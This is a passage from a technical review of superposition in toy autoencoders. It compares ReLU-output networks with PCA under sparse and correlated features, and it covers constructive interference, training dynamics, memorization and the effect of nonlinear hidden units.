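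### The link to compressed sensing

The expression E ln(n/E) was already well known from compressed sensing. A signal with n coordinates, only k of them non-zero, can be recovered from a number of random linear measurements proportional to k ln(n/k). In the autoencoder, the hidden units are the measurements and E corresponds to k.

A counting argument makes the expression E ln(n/E) plausible. There are about 10^135 ways to choose which 50 of 10,000 features are active, and the hidden vector must differ for nearly all of them. The natural logarithm of that number is about 312, not far from 50 × ln(200) = 265. The ReLU network has a more direct reason. An active feature stands out only if its value exceeds the threshold, which is about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the noise. Since the noise variance is proportional to E/m, m must be at least some multiple of E ln(n/E) for a feature of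 ordinary size to exceed the threshold.

According to Guo and colleagues, the compressed-sensing bound is used to estimate how much superposition can hold by Elhage and colleagues and by Klindt and colleagues (2026) in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. That bound concerns what a decoder can recover from directions that are already fixed, whereas Guo and colleagues ask which features a network should store if it can choose the directions. Citing Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, they connect the two questions by saying that the width at which a single thresholding step can no longer decode fixed directions scales in the same way as the width below which storing every feature is no longer worthwhile.

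The formula also allows n/E, the ratio of total to active features, to grow exponentially with m/E. If the number of active features stays fixed, doubling the width squares the ratio that the network can store. This agrees with a fact from high-dimensional geometry that Elhage and colleagues cite in support of superposition. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The number of features active together therefore limits a wide network much more than the total number of features does.

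Given enough noiseless measurements, a compressed-sensing algorithm recovers the input exactly. The ReLU-output network can store all the features above the critical width, but they still interfere with each other as long as m is smaller than n, and the network's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/m.

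## Correlated features bring PCA back

The ReLU-output network's advantage over PCA has so far depended on independent features, but features of real data tend to occur together. For example, a picture that contains fur is likely to contain ears and eyes. Correlation makes PCA better, because it concentrates the variance in fewer directions and leaves smaller eigenvalues to discard. Correlation also makes an antipodal pair worse if its two features are often active together.

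### Two features that occur together

The earlier calculation for two features and one hidden unit extends to any amount of co-occurrence. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and both are active at once with probability q. Active features still take independent values between 0 and 1.

As before, the antipodal pair W = (1, −1) has an average squared error of 1/3 when both features are active and no error otherwise, so its loss is q/3.

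If the features are positively correlated, PCA uses the shared direction W = (0.707, 0.707), so both outputs equal the average of the two features. The squared error on an input is (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which averages p/3 − q/4. The outputs are never negative, so a ReLU doesn't change them.

| How the two features occur | q | Loss with a shared direction | Loss of an antipodal pair with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
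| Never together | 0 | p/3 | 0 |
| Independently | p² | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 |
| Always together | p | p/12 | p/3 |

The two losses are equal when q = 4p/7. The shared direction has a lower loss if the probability that one feature is active, given that the other is, exceeds 4/7. For independent features this conditional probability is p, which gives the threshold of 4/7 found earlier. For correlated features, the threshold doesn't depend on how rare they are. Suppose two features each appear in one input in a million, but nearly always together. A network with one unit available for them has a lower loss if it stores their average than if it stores them as an antipodal pair.

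The reason is the sign of the interference. On the input (0.7, 0.5), the antipodal pair returns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the first feature. The shared direction returns 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6, where 0.35 comes from the first feature and 0.25 is interference from the second. This interference brings the output closer to the correct value of 0.7, but only because the features usually occur together. On the input (0.7, 0), the shared direction returns 0.35 for both features instead of 0.7 and 0.

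### Where trained networks place correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU-output networks on two kinds of dependent features. In a correlated set, all the features are active in the same inputs, but their values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active in any input.

Elhage and colleagues describe an "order of preferences" for correlated features:

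1. If there is room, the network stores correlated features at right angles to each other. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the vectors within each pair were perpendicular.
2. If there is too little room, it places them side by side, so that the interference between them is positive. This happened with three correlated pairs in two dimensions.
3. If there is less room still, it gives them the same vector and stores only their principal component, (a + b)/√2 for two features a and b. The difference between them is lost.

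Anticorrelated features end up in opposite directions.

Most of this order follows from the two-feature losses. Two correlated pairs fit into two dimensions as two antipodal pairs, and the loss depends on which features share an axis. If the two features on each axis come from different correlated pairs, they are both active with probability p², and the total loss is 2p²/3. If each axis holds one correlated pair, the total loss is 2p/3. At p = 0.1, these losses are 0.0067 and 0.067. Two anticorrelated pairs do better when each pair has its own axis, because the two features on an axis are then never active together. The network can then reconstruct all four features from two hidden units without error.

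In a larger network with ten hidden units and 20 features in two correlated sets of ten, the vectors within each set were also nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If large networks arranged their features this way, the features active on one narrow kind of input would hardly interfere with each other, even though the layer stored far more features than it had dimensions. They present this as a possibility and did not test it outside the toy model.

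### From a hexagon to principal components

Elhage and colleagues then varied the density of the features, using three correlated pairs in two dimensions. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their values were independent.

| Activation probability p (approximate) | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All six features, in a hexagon with correlated features side by side |
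| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair collapsed onto its principal component |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs collapsed |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs collapsed |
| Above 0.5 | The most PCA-like solution |

A short calculation helps explain why the hexagon appears only on sparse data. When exactly one pair is active, a network that has collapsed the pair can at best return the average of the two values for both features, which leaves an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. A regular hexagon whose vectors have a squared length of 0.8, with biases of −0.1, has an error of about 0.042 on the same inputs. The hexagon would always be better if no more than one pair were ever active, so the collapse at higher densities presumably comes from inputs with two or three active pairs. These make up about 5% of nonzero inputs at p = 0.05 and 57% at p = 0.5.

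Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. In their words, PCA becomes better "as features become more correlated", and superposition becomes better as they become sparser. Their experiment supports the claim about sparsity. It doesn't test the claim about correlation, because in this setup the correlation changes along with the density, and in the opposite direction. The correlation coefficient within a pair is

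3(1 − p) / (4 − 3p),

which is 0.74 at p = 0.05, 0.6 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 1, where every feature is always active and only the independent values remain. The network moves toward PCA as its features become less correlated, so density must be responsible. The evidence for an effect of correlation comes from comparing correlated with independent features at the same density, as in the two-feature calculation.

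### Interference that adds to the signal

In these experiments a collapsed pair is a loss, because the network can no longer tell its two features apart. Prieto and colleagues argue that features overlap for a better reason when many of them vary together. Their starting point is the output of the linear network on centered features,

x'_i = ‖W_i‖² x_i + N_i,

where N_i is the interference from all other features. Writing e_i for the error x_i − x'_i and rearranging gives

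N_i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − e_i.

If the covariance matrix has rank m or less, all the data lie in the principal subspace and PCA reconstructs them exactly. The error e_i is then zero, which leaves

N_i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i.

The interference is proportional to the feature itself. If a feature's representation vector has a squared length of 0.3, the model recovers 30% of the feature directly, and interference from the other features adds the missing 70%. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

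In real data the covariance matrix rarely has such a low rank, but a few directions often hold most of the variance. Interference then equals the missing part of the signal minus an error. In the earlier example of two features with correlation 0.8, PCA reconstructs the input (1.0, 0.6) as (0.8, 0.8). The first feature contributes 0.5 directly to its own reconstruction, which leaves 0.5 missing. Interference from the second feature adds 0.3, so the error is 0.2. These errors are smaller when the eigenvalues fall faster.

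Prieto and colleagues say their data differ in this way from the correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues, in which every principal component accounts for a significant share of the variance. In sparse pairs, the discarded difference (a − b)/√2 has about a seventh as much variance as the component the network keeps.

A ReLU-output network can arrange its vectors so that most interference supports the right outputs, and also use a negative bias and the ReLU to remove the remaining interference on inactive features.

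*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a related distinction for directions that researchers extract from trained networks. It defines the effective interference between two features by combining their overlap with how often and how strongly they are active together. Two directions that overlap a great deal have no effective interference if they are never active together. The paper calls an interaction "constructive" if it makes the reconstructed vector larger and "destructive" if it makes the vector smaller. A larger reconstruction can be less accurate, so "constructive" means something different there than it does here.

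### Why weight decay favors shared directions

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which has much the same effect as penalizing the sum of squared weights. Prieto and colleagues point out that PCA needs a smaller sum than filtering does.

To filter interference with a ReLU, the network has to return each feature at close to full strength by itself, so each representation vector needs a length near 1. If the network stores all n features this way, the squared weights add up to about n, compared with exactly m when W^T W is a projection onto m dimensions. With 10,000 features and 1,000 hidden units, the sums are about 10,000 and 1,000.

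This argument compares only the weights. A projection also loses the variance outside the principal subspace, so the saving favors the projection overall only if that loss is small or the penalty is strong. For independent features with equal variance, all eigenvalues are equal, so the loss is large and the argument is weak.

Kunin and colleagues proved that, in a linear network, a penalty of strength α shrinks directions with small eigenvalues the most and removes those with eigenvalues below α. Suppose ten features with p = 0.01 always occur together. The direction in which they rise together has an eigenvalue of about 0.026, while an equally rare independent feature has a variance of 0.0033. With α = 0.005, a linear network would return about 80% of the variation along the shared direction and drop the independent feature. The network can therefore keep a rare feature as part of a group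 even if it would drop that feature on its own.

### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on synthetic data with 12 binary features, which stand for the months of the year. For each input, they chose a random month, treated it as an angle on a circle and added a little noise. The closer a feature's month was to that angle, the more likely the feature was to be active. With the paper's settings, the nearest month was active with probability 0.95, a month three months away with probability 0.12, and the opposite month with probability below 0.001.

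They trained a linear network and a ReLU-output network at different widths m. The linear network learned the projection onto the top m principal components at every width, as it should. The ReLU-output network changed its solution as it became wider:

- Below m = 6, it also arranged the features in the circle given by the top principal components.
- From m = 6 to m = 10, it stored them as antipodal pairs.
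- At m = 12, with as many hidden units as features, W^T W was close to the identity matrix and the circle had disappeared.

The change happens at the smallest width where 12 features fit into antipodal pairs. The circular data also suit these pairs unusually well, because with the same settings, two opposite months are both active in only about one input in 200, compared with one in eight if they were independent.

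The match with PCA at small widths may be looser than this description suggests. In an appendix, Prieto and colleagues say the linear and ReLU-output networks are similar at widths of 2 and 3 and diverge at larger ones. They report the same pattern for features arranged on the circle, a figure of eight and a sphere. The data are also fairly dense, with about four of the 12 features active in an average input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of correlation from that of density.

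### Ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues also trained the network on real text, in a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each word is one feature, equal to 1 if the word appears in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples. The features are known in advance, as in the original toy model, but their frequencies and correlations come from real text.

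With 200 hidden units, the words' representation vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. A cluster of science words split further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 hidden units and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. Clusters also formed among words that the network reconstructed badly, recovering less than 30% of each word's variance (R² below 0.3). A network can therefore place a word near related words without storing much information about that word.

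The months again formed a circle, this time in a ReLU-output network with 1,000 hidden units. In the text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and PCA on the features for the 12 months gives the same circle. Prieto and colleagues then trained a decoder without a ReLU to recover the months from the hidden units. It reached an R² of 0.98, although no two month vectors were at right angles.

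That result shows that a linear decoder can easily read the months, but it is weaker evidence that their interference is constructive. A hidden layer this wide has room for 12 overlapping but linearly independent vectors, and a linear decoder can then undo the overlaps whether or not the months are correlated.

The evidence from "Beatles" is more direct. The researchers compared how well the network reconstructs a word in its normal context and when that word is the only active feature. If interference only did harm, the network would always reconstruct the word better alone. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² on the validation data was above 0.5 in context but almost zero for each word alone. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

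For example, suppose the representation vector of "Beatles" has a squared length of 0.4, its output has a bias of −0.4, and related words such as "Lennon" together add 0.5. The output is then 0 for "Beatles" alone, 0.5 for "Beatles" with the related words, and 0.1 for the related words alone. The network uses the related words as evidence, while the negative bias keeps them from producing a large false output by themselves. But the network misses "Beatles" when the word appears in an unusual context.

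"Christmas" behaves in a similar way. When it appears alone, its output is only 0.2, but words such as "December" raise that output in 81% of the samples that contain "Christmas". If all the months are present, as in a text about a whole year, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

Different groups of words can be at different stages in the same network. As the hidden layer became wider, the months moved to nearly perpendicular directions, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. When each sample is a longer block of text, more words are active, but fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder can reproduce more of the ReLU-output network's reconstruction.

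To classify individual words, Prieto and colleagues tested a network with 800 hidden units and counted a word as recovered if a decoder passed a threshold of 0.5. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder. Constructive interference therefore did not replace filtering in this network, since most of the recovered words still needed a nonlinear decoder.

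The main patterns also appeared in a second collection of web text, where the days of the week formed a circle. They appeared again in a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained to report which words had occurred so far. That task still trains the network to reproduce its input, so the result doesn't show that training to predict the next word leads to the same arrangement.

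Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is much simpler than a language model, that they studied only tied weights, and that they cannot fully explain mathematically when each mechanism dominates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the outcome depends on the feature distribution and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

Circles can also arise for another reason. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 (sums wrap around to 0 after 112), using data in which no two numbers occurred together more often than any others. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it calculated with the sines and cosines of angles, which trace out a circle when plotted. Keeping only the directions that hold these values reduced accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing them reduced it to 3%. A circle in a network's weights therefore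 doesn't show that correlated features share directions unless the data also has matching correlations.

### Does PCA on correlated features count as superposition?

Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions", and say the linear network does not exhibit it. Prieto and colleagues call PCA on correlated features "linear superposition". The two groups agree about what the linear network computes but define superposition differently.

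Elhage and colleagues count stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the representation vectors. For the best linear network, this sum is m however strongly the features are correlated, so by this count the network never stores more features than its m hidden dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues don't count. They say that a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

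- Each feature's representation vector overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- Some decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

If a linear decoder can recover a feature this well, its superposition is linear. If only a nonlinear decoder can, it is non-linear.

| Case | More than m features by squared length? | Prieto and colleagues' term |
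|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, two hidden units | No | Not superposition |
| Two features 60 degrees apart, two hidden units | No | Linear superposition |
| PCA on n overlapping features whose covariance has rank m | No | Linear superposition |
| Sparse antipodal pair with a ReLU, one hidden unit | Yes | Non-linear superposition |

A covariance of rank m illustrates the disagreement. The network recovers all n features perfectly from m hidden units, which is more features than dimensions if each named property counts as a feature. But only m numbers determine all n values, so the hidden layer holds no extra independent information. For example, if two features always have the same value, one hidden unit is enough for both, without sparsity or a ReLU.

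The broader definition also includes cases where the network gains nothing. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart in two dimensions meet both conditions because a linear decoder can undo their overlap, but two perpendicular vectors would store the same information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adopts the definition but notes that it can hold for a set of m or fewer features. The survey therefore adds a packing degree, the number of recoverable features in superposition divided by m. Only a value above 1 means that the network has more recoverable features than dimensions.

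The 800-unit network has 522 words in linear superposition, or 0.65 per hidden unit. Adding the 4,073 words that needed a nonlinear decoder raises this to about 5.7 per hidden unit. The network therefore recovers more words than it has hidden units only if the nonlinearly decoded words are counted.

The tolerance also matters. By the survey's calculation, the best linear decoder recovers exactly half the variance of each feature in an independent antipodal pair, however sparse the features are. With a threshold of 0.5, the pair is therefore exactly on the border between linear and non-linear superposition, even though it is the standard example of an arrangement that depends on the ReLU. A higher threshold would put it clearly on the non-linear side, but would probably also reduce the number of words in linear superposition. A collapsed pair of sparse features that always occur together raises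 the opposite problem. Returning their average recovers about 87% of each feature's variance, so both pass a threshold of 0.5 even though the network cannot tell them apart.

Whether superposition explains the patterns in real networks depends on how it is defined. Apollo Research's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition does not explain the circles and clusters that researchers find among extracted features. If superposition means only representing more features than there are dimensions, it doesn't explain why January lies next to February. Under the broader definition, the circle of months is itself a case of superposition, and the covariance of the data explains it.

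The claim that superposition requires sparse features and a ReLU is true if superposition means storing more than m independent features. It is false if superposition includes any recoverable features with overlapping vectors, because PCA produces those whenever correlated features share a principal direction. Overlapping vectors in a trained network are therefore not enough to show that it stores more than PCA could. Showing that requires counting the features that a nonlinear decoder can recover and a linear one cannot.

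## What gradient descent finds, and in what order

Training does not always reach the best weights for a network. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A linear network trained this way learns the principal directions roughly in decreasing order of variance and nearly always ends at PCA. A network with a ReLU on its output can also pass through a PCA-like stage, but it may then settle on weights that aren't the best ones.

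### Directions with more variance grow faster

Suppose one row of W in a tied linear network points along a principal direction with variance λ, and no other row overlaps with it. If the row has length w, the network returns a fraction a = w² of the variation along that direction. The average squared error there is λ(1 − a)². If we measure time so that the weights follow the slope of half this error, w grows at the rate 2λw(1 − w²). Since a = w² changes 2w times as fast as w,

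da/dt = 4λa(1 − a).

Growth is slow at first because a small weight has little effect on the output. It is fastest at a = 0.5 and stops at a = 1. From a starting value a_0, the strength a follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = a_0 / (a_0 + (1 − a_0) e^(−4λt)).

Increasing a from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 1.73 time units if λ = 1 and 17.3 if λ = 0.1. The table tracks a network with two hidden units as it learns both directions at once.

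| Time | Strength, λ = 1 | Strength, λ = 0.1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.098 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.003 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.052 | 0.090 |
| 17.3 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.000 |

Between times 3 and 10, the network is near one of Baldi and Hornik's saddle points, where it captures the first direction but not the second. The loss hardly moves during this period, so someone watching it might conclude that training had finished.

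*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) introduced this analysis for linear networks with separate weights in each layer. It shows that the time needed to learn a relationship between inputs and targets is inversely proportional to the relationship's strength. For an untied autoencoder, the same calculation gives a rate of 2λ instead of 4λ, so the network learns the components in the same order but takes twice as long.

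Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, and starting weights that keep the different directions from competing for hidden units. Their formula also fitted simulations that started from small random weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) explains why the special start matters so little. If the weights start very small, they line up with the right directions while still tiny, and the directions then grow one after another. Smaller starting weights make the plateaus longer, but the drops between them take about the same time.

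### The subspace comes quickly, the individual directions slowly

The unequal penalties of Bao and colleagues only weakly push a linear network to match its hidden units to individual principal directions. Their plot of the loss shows a ring-shaped valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. Training quickly descends to the ring, where the network has the right subspace, and then moves slowly around it toward the right rotation.

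Gradient descent converges more slowly when the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature near the minimum is larger. Bao and colleagues also analyzed nested dropout, which trains the network to reconstruct its input from only the first few hidden units. With m hidden units, the ratio for nested dropout is at least 8(m − 1)², which is 2,888 when m is 20. On synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, networks with many hidden units did not get even moderately close to the individual directions in 50,000 passes through the data with either method.

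The training loss barely shows any of this, so a flat loss curve doesn't mean that the hidden units have stopped changing. Training found the individual directions much faster when Bao and colleagues added a term to each update that rotates the hidden space without affecting the reconstructions, so the slowness isn't inherent in the problem.

### Large starting weights can trap a tied network

With a single hidden unit, all directions compete for one row of W. Under gradient descent, the ratio of the row's component along a direction with variance λ_1 to its component along one with variance λ_2 grows exponentially at the rate

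(λ_1 − λ_2)(2 − ‖w‖²),

where ‖w‖² is the row's squared length. For the two features with correlation 0.8, whose eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, a row of length 1 multiplies this ratio by about 5 in each time unit. With eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99, the ratio grows by only 2%.

If the squared length is above 2, the rate changes sign and the row turns toward directions with less variance. Normally this doesn't last, because the row also shrinks toward length 1. But it shrinks only while the hidden unit responds to the data. If the row turns into directions in which the training data do not vary before it has shrunk enough, it stops shrinking and stays there.

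An example with two inputs shows why the network can't get out. Let the first input have variance 1 and the second always be zero, with W = (w_1, w_2). The loss is

(1 − w_1²)² + w_1² w_2² = 1 + w_1² (w_2² − 2) + w_1⁴.

PCA gives W = (1, 0) and no error. At W = (0, 1.5) the loss is 1, and any small nonzero w_1 increases it, because the error on the second output grows more than the error on the first output shrinks. In an untied network, the decoder could set its weight for the second output to zero. With tied weights, the encoder shares that weight, w_2, and changing it has no effect on the loss while w_1 is zero.

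Golikov and colleagues worked out when random starting weights lead to such a trap in large networks with far fewer hidden units than inputs. Let κ be the initial squared length of a row and let w_0 be the fraction of directions in which the training data have no variance. Training ends in the trap if κ is above 2 and

κ² w_0² / (κ − 1) > 4.

κ must exceed about 15 if half of the directions have no variance, but 3.6 is enough if 90% have none. Gaussian data have directions with no variance only when there are fewer training examples than inputs.

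Experiments on a small set of photographs agreed with these predictions. The theorem covers only fixed periods of training in the limit of large networks, but Golikov and colleagues also show that the trapped states are local minima in finite networks. The trap is easy to avoid in practice because Xavier initialization, a common default, gives each row an average squared length of 2n/(n + m), which is always below 2.

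### A PCA-like stage before superposition

Elhage and colleagues tracked a ReLU-output network with six features and three hidden units during training. The features came in two triples, and those in the same triple were always active together. The loss fell in distinct stages, each matching a simple geometric change in the six representation vectors. The network first learned a linear PCA solution. By the end, the vectors lay at the corners of an octahedron, with each pair of opposite corners holding one feature from each triple.

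The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix suggest why PCA came first. In each triple, the direction in which all three features rise together has eigenvalue 5p/6 − 3p²/4. The other four directions have eigenvalue p/12. At p = 0.1 these are 0.076 and 0.0083, so a linear network learns the two shared directions about nine times as fast as the other four.

A ReLU-output network with very small weights behaves almost like a linear one. Its best bias for each feature is then the feature's average, p/2, which keeps the outputs positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them. The ReLU starts to matter when negative interference exceeds the bias in size. A fully active feature reaches that point with an overlap of −0.05 at p = 0.1, but only −0.005 at p = 0.01, so the linear stage should end at smaller weights when the data is sparser.

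If training stopped at the PCA solution on sparse data, the loss would be higher than necessary. With three hidden units, PCA has a loss of p/4, while the octahedron has a loss of p² because its errors occur only when both triples are active. The octahedron therefore has the lower loss whenever p is below 1/4. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.025 for PCA and 0.010 for the octahedron.

The octahedron seemed to be a strong attractor, but training didn't always reach it the same way. In some runs, the features organized into antipodal pairs without the intermediate shapes seen in others. Elhage and colleagues connect the early stage to a theorem that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation first, though they note that their data don't exactly meet its conditions. A few runs of one small network aren't enough to show that PCA always comes first.

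Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, provide more systematic evidence from a different kind of autoencoder, which has a nonlinear hidden layer and a linear decoder. They derived equations for the loss during training and compared them with a network that had 1,000 inputs and three hidden units. The loss fell in steps, and its successive plateaus matched the error of PCA with an increasing number of components. The equations use only the covariance matrix of the inputs, yet they also predicted the training curves of networks trained on 10,000 grayscale photographs.

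After finding the principal subspace, networks with an S-shaped activation function shrank their encoder weights and enlarged their decoder weights, which kept the hidden units in the range where the function is nearly linear. Networks with ReLU hidden units learned large positive biases, which similarly kept the units in their linear range. Both kinds of network ended up acting like linear ones. They could not have done better, because no encoder can beat PCA when the decoder is affine. The experiments therefore support the idea that nonlinear networks learn PCA first, but they can't show what happens next when a solution better than PCA exists.

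Theory doesn't yet settle what gradient descent finds, or in what order, when the output has a ReLU. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of stepwise learning for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, but describes the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) analyzes ReLU networks that learn linear functions, including copying the input. It notes that some of their saddle points have no direction of downward curvature, which makes it harder to prove that training escapes them.

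### Jumps between arrangements

Later in training, the arrangement of features can change abruptly. Elhage and colleagues followed one network with many equal features, all of which ended up in antipodal pairs. Before that, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values, and the loss dropped at the same moments. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such jumps, each too small to see.

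*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* identifies the plateaus between jumps in a model with six features and two hidden dimensions, where exactly one feature is active in each input. Regular polygons are critical points of the loss, so training slows down near them. The researchers started some networks close to a square, which stores four features and drops two. These networks moved to a pentagon, then learned to output the average value, 1/12, for the sixth feature, which lowered the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618.

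The hexagon has an even lower loss, 0.0482, but no network in the experiments moved to it from the pentagon, because the pentagon is a local minimum. Suppose the sixth feature gets a vector of small length ε. Its own reconstruction improves, which lowers the loss by about 0.10ε². But its bias is now positive, so the ReLU no longer blocks interference from the other five features, and this raises the loss by about 0.19ε².

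The same paper compares training with Bayesian sampling, which draws whole sets of weights at random and favors those that fit the data well. With few examples, most samples were close to the pentagon. Somewhere between 600 and 700 examples, this changed, and most samples were close to the hexagon. The gradient descent experiments used 1,000 examples, more than enough to favor the hexagon, but the networks stopped at the pentagon because of their starting point.

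A network can also learn features in parallel instead of one at a time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares networks with and without superposition on a task with 1,024 features. The network without superposition learned features in order of importance and learned only about the first 400, while the network with superposition learned all of them in parallel. The network with superposition had lower loss only in the middle of training, because its many small errors added up to less than the total error on features the other network had not yet learned.

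### How reliably training finds the best arrangement

Because small networks can get stuck in poor solutions, researchers often train many and show the best. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimize than those with three. In their experiment on distorted pentagons, they trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. For a variant with ten features, five hidden units and a second ReLU in the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks for each picture. The typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but a single run may not produce the tidy shapes in such pictures.

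Larger networks are more consistent. Guo and colleagues repeated several of their experiments with 10,000 features from ten random starts. The loss and the number of stored features varied too little between runs to see in their plots, and training for longer, up to 50,000 steps, made no difference. The runs could still all have missed the best solution by the same amount. But Cowsik and colleagues' hand-built matrix did about as well as their trained ones, which suggests that many arrangements of a wide network are about equally good, so it matters less which one training finds.

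### With few examples, the network stores data points

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of fresh random inputs. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, instead trained the ReLU-output network on a fixed set of T examples. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability p = 0.001, so an example had ten active features on average. The researchers scaled every example to length 1, and their main experiment used two hidden units.

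When the network was trained on few examples, the representation vectors of the features looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had memorized the examples and represented each one as if it were a feature.

This works for the same reason as the feature pentagon. Two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so each example has a nearly separate set of outputs. If the sets don't overlap at all, the network can reproduce every example exactly, provided that the hidden vectors have a squared length of

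1 / (1 − cos(360°/T)).

For T = 5 this is 1.447, the value at which the bias removed all interference in the feature pentagon. It rises to 46 for 30 examples and 507 for 100, so memorizing more examples requires larger weights. A linear network with two hidden units could reproduce at most three such examples, because its outputs lie in a plane.

With many examples, the network stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With an intermediate number of examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the loss on new data was higher than with fewer or more examples. More training data therefore made the network worse before making it better, an effect researchers call double descent.

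Outside researchers Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn replicated the main pattern in comments published with the paper. In Jermyn's networks, however, features became dominant at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the reason. When he varied p, the networks began to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. The strength of weight decay didn't affect this threshold. The threshold was less consistent in wider networks.

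A repeated example can take the place of a feature even in a large dataset. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn five features, but included one example five times. The network stored that example in the pentagon along with four features and left out the fifth.

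## Which parts of the set-up matter: placement of the nonlinearity, decoder and loss

Adding a ReLU after the decoder is enough to remove the PCA limit. Most of the networks so far have had a linear hidden layer, a single-layer decoder and a loss computed over every output. The PCA limit depends on only some of these choices.

### Nonlinear hidden units with a linear output

Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, concluded that nonlinear hidden units bring an autoencoder no benefit and that an SVD gives the best weights directly. Some researchers in the 1980s saw such autoencoders as a promising way to compress data. The affine-decoder bound explains why these networks can't beat PCA, but they can come as close to it as we like because most activation functions are nearly linear over a small enough range.

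The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is close to 1/2 + z/4 when z is small. Suppose the encoder shrinks a principal component score to a tenth of its size before applying the sigmoid. The decoder can then multiply the result by 40 and subtract 20, which reconstructs a score of 1 as 0.9992. If the encoder shrinks the score to a hundredth of its size, and the decoder multiplies by 400 and subtracts 200, the reconstructed score is 0.99999.

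Bourlard and Kamp tried this on 60 vectors of speech data, each with 16 numbers, using five hidden units. Training from the SVD weights could not lower the error further, and training from random weights got stuck at higher errors.

A hidden unit that outputs only the sign of its input has no linear range, however small the weights. Kögler and colleagues wanted a network that could not reproduce PCA, so they chose the sign function. The PCA limit still applies to this network, but the network generally can't reach it.

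### A claim that seems to contradict this

Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck (2000), in *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA*, argue that autoencoders with nonlinear hidden units can do things that PCA can't, including nonlinear classification. They call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misperception.

Japkowicz and colleagues disagree with Bourlard and Kamp mostly about what to measure. Bourlard and Kamp compare the lowest average squared error each method can reach, while Japkowicz and colleagues look at how the reconstruction error varies from one input to another. As a function of the input, this error is flat or has a single valley for a linear autoencoder. With nonlinear hidden units it can have several valleys, depending on the task, which suits data that fall into separate groups.

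For example, suppose the data form two tight clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network has one hidden unit. PCA reconstructs every point on the line through the clusters exactly, including (0.2, 0.2), which is far from both clusters. Now give the hidden unit an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, and make its weights very large. Its output is then close to −1 or 1 for nearly every input, and a linear decoder maps these two values to the two cluster centers. The network reconstructs (0.2, 0.2) as (1, 1), with a squared error of 1.28. Someone using reconstruction error to detect inputs unlike the training data would therefore catch this point with the network but miss it with PCA.

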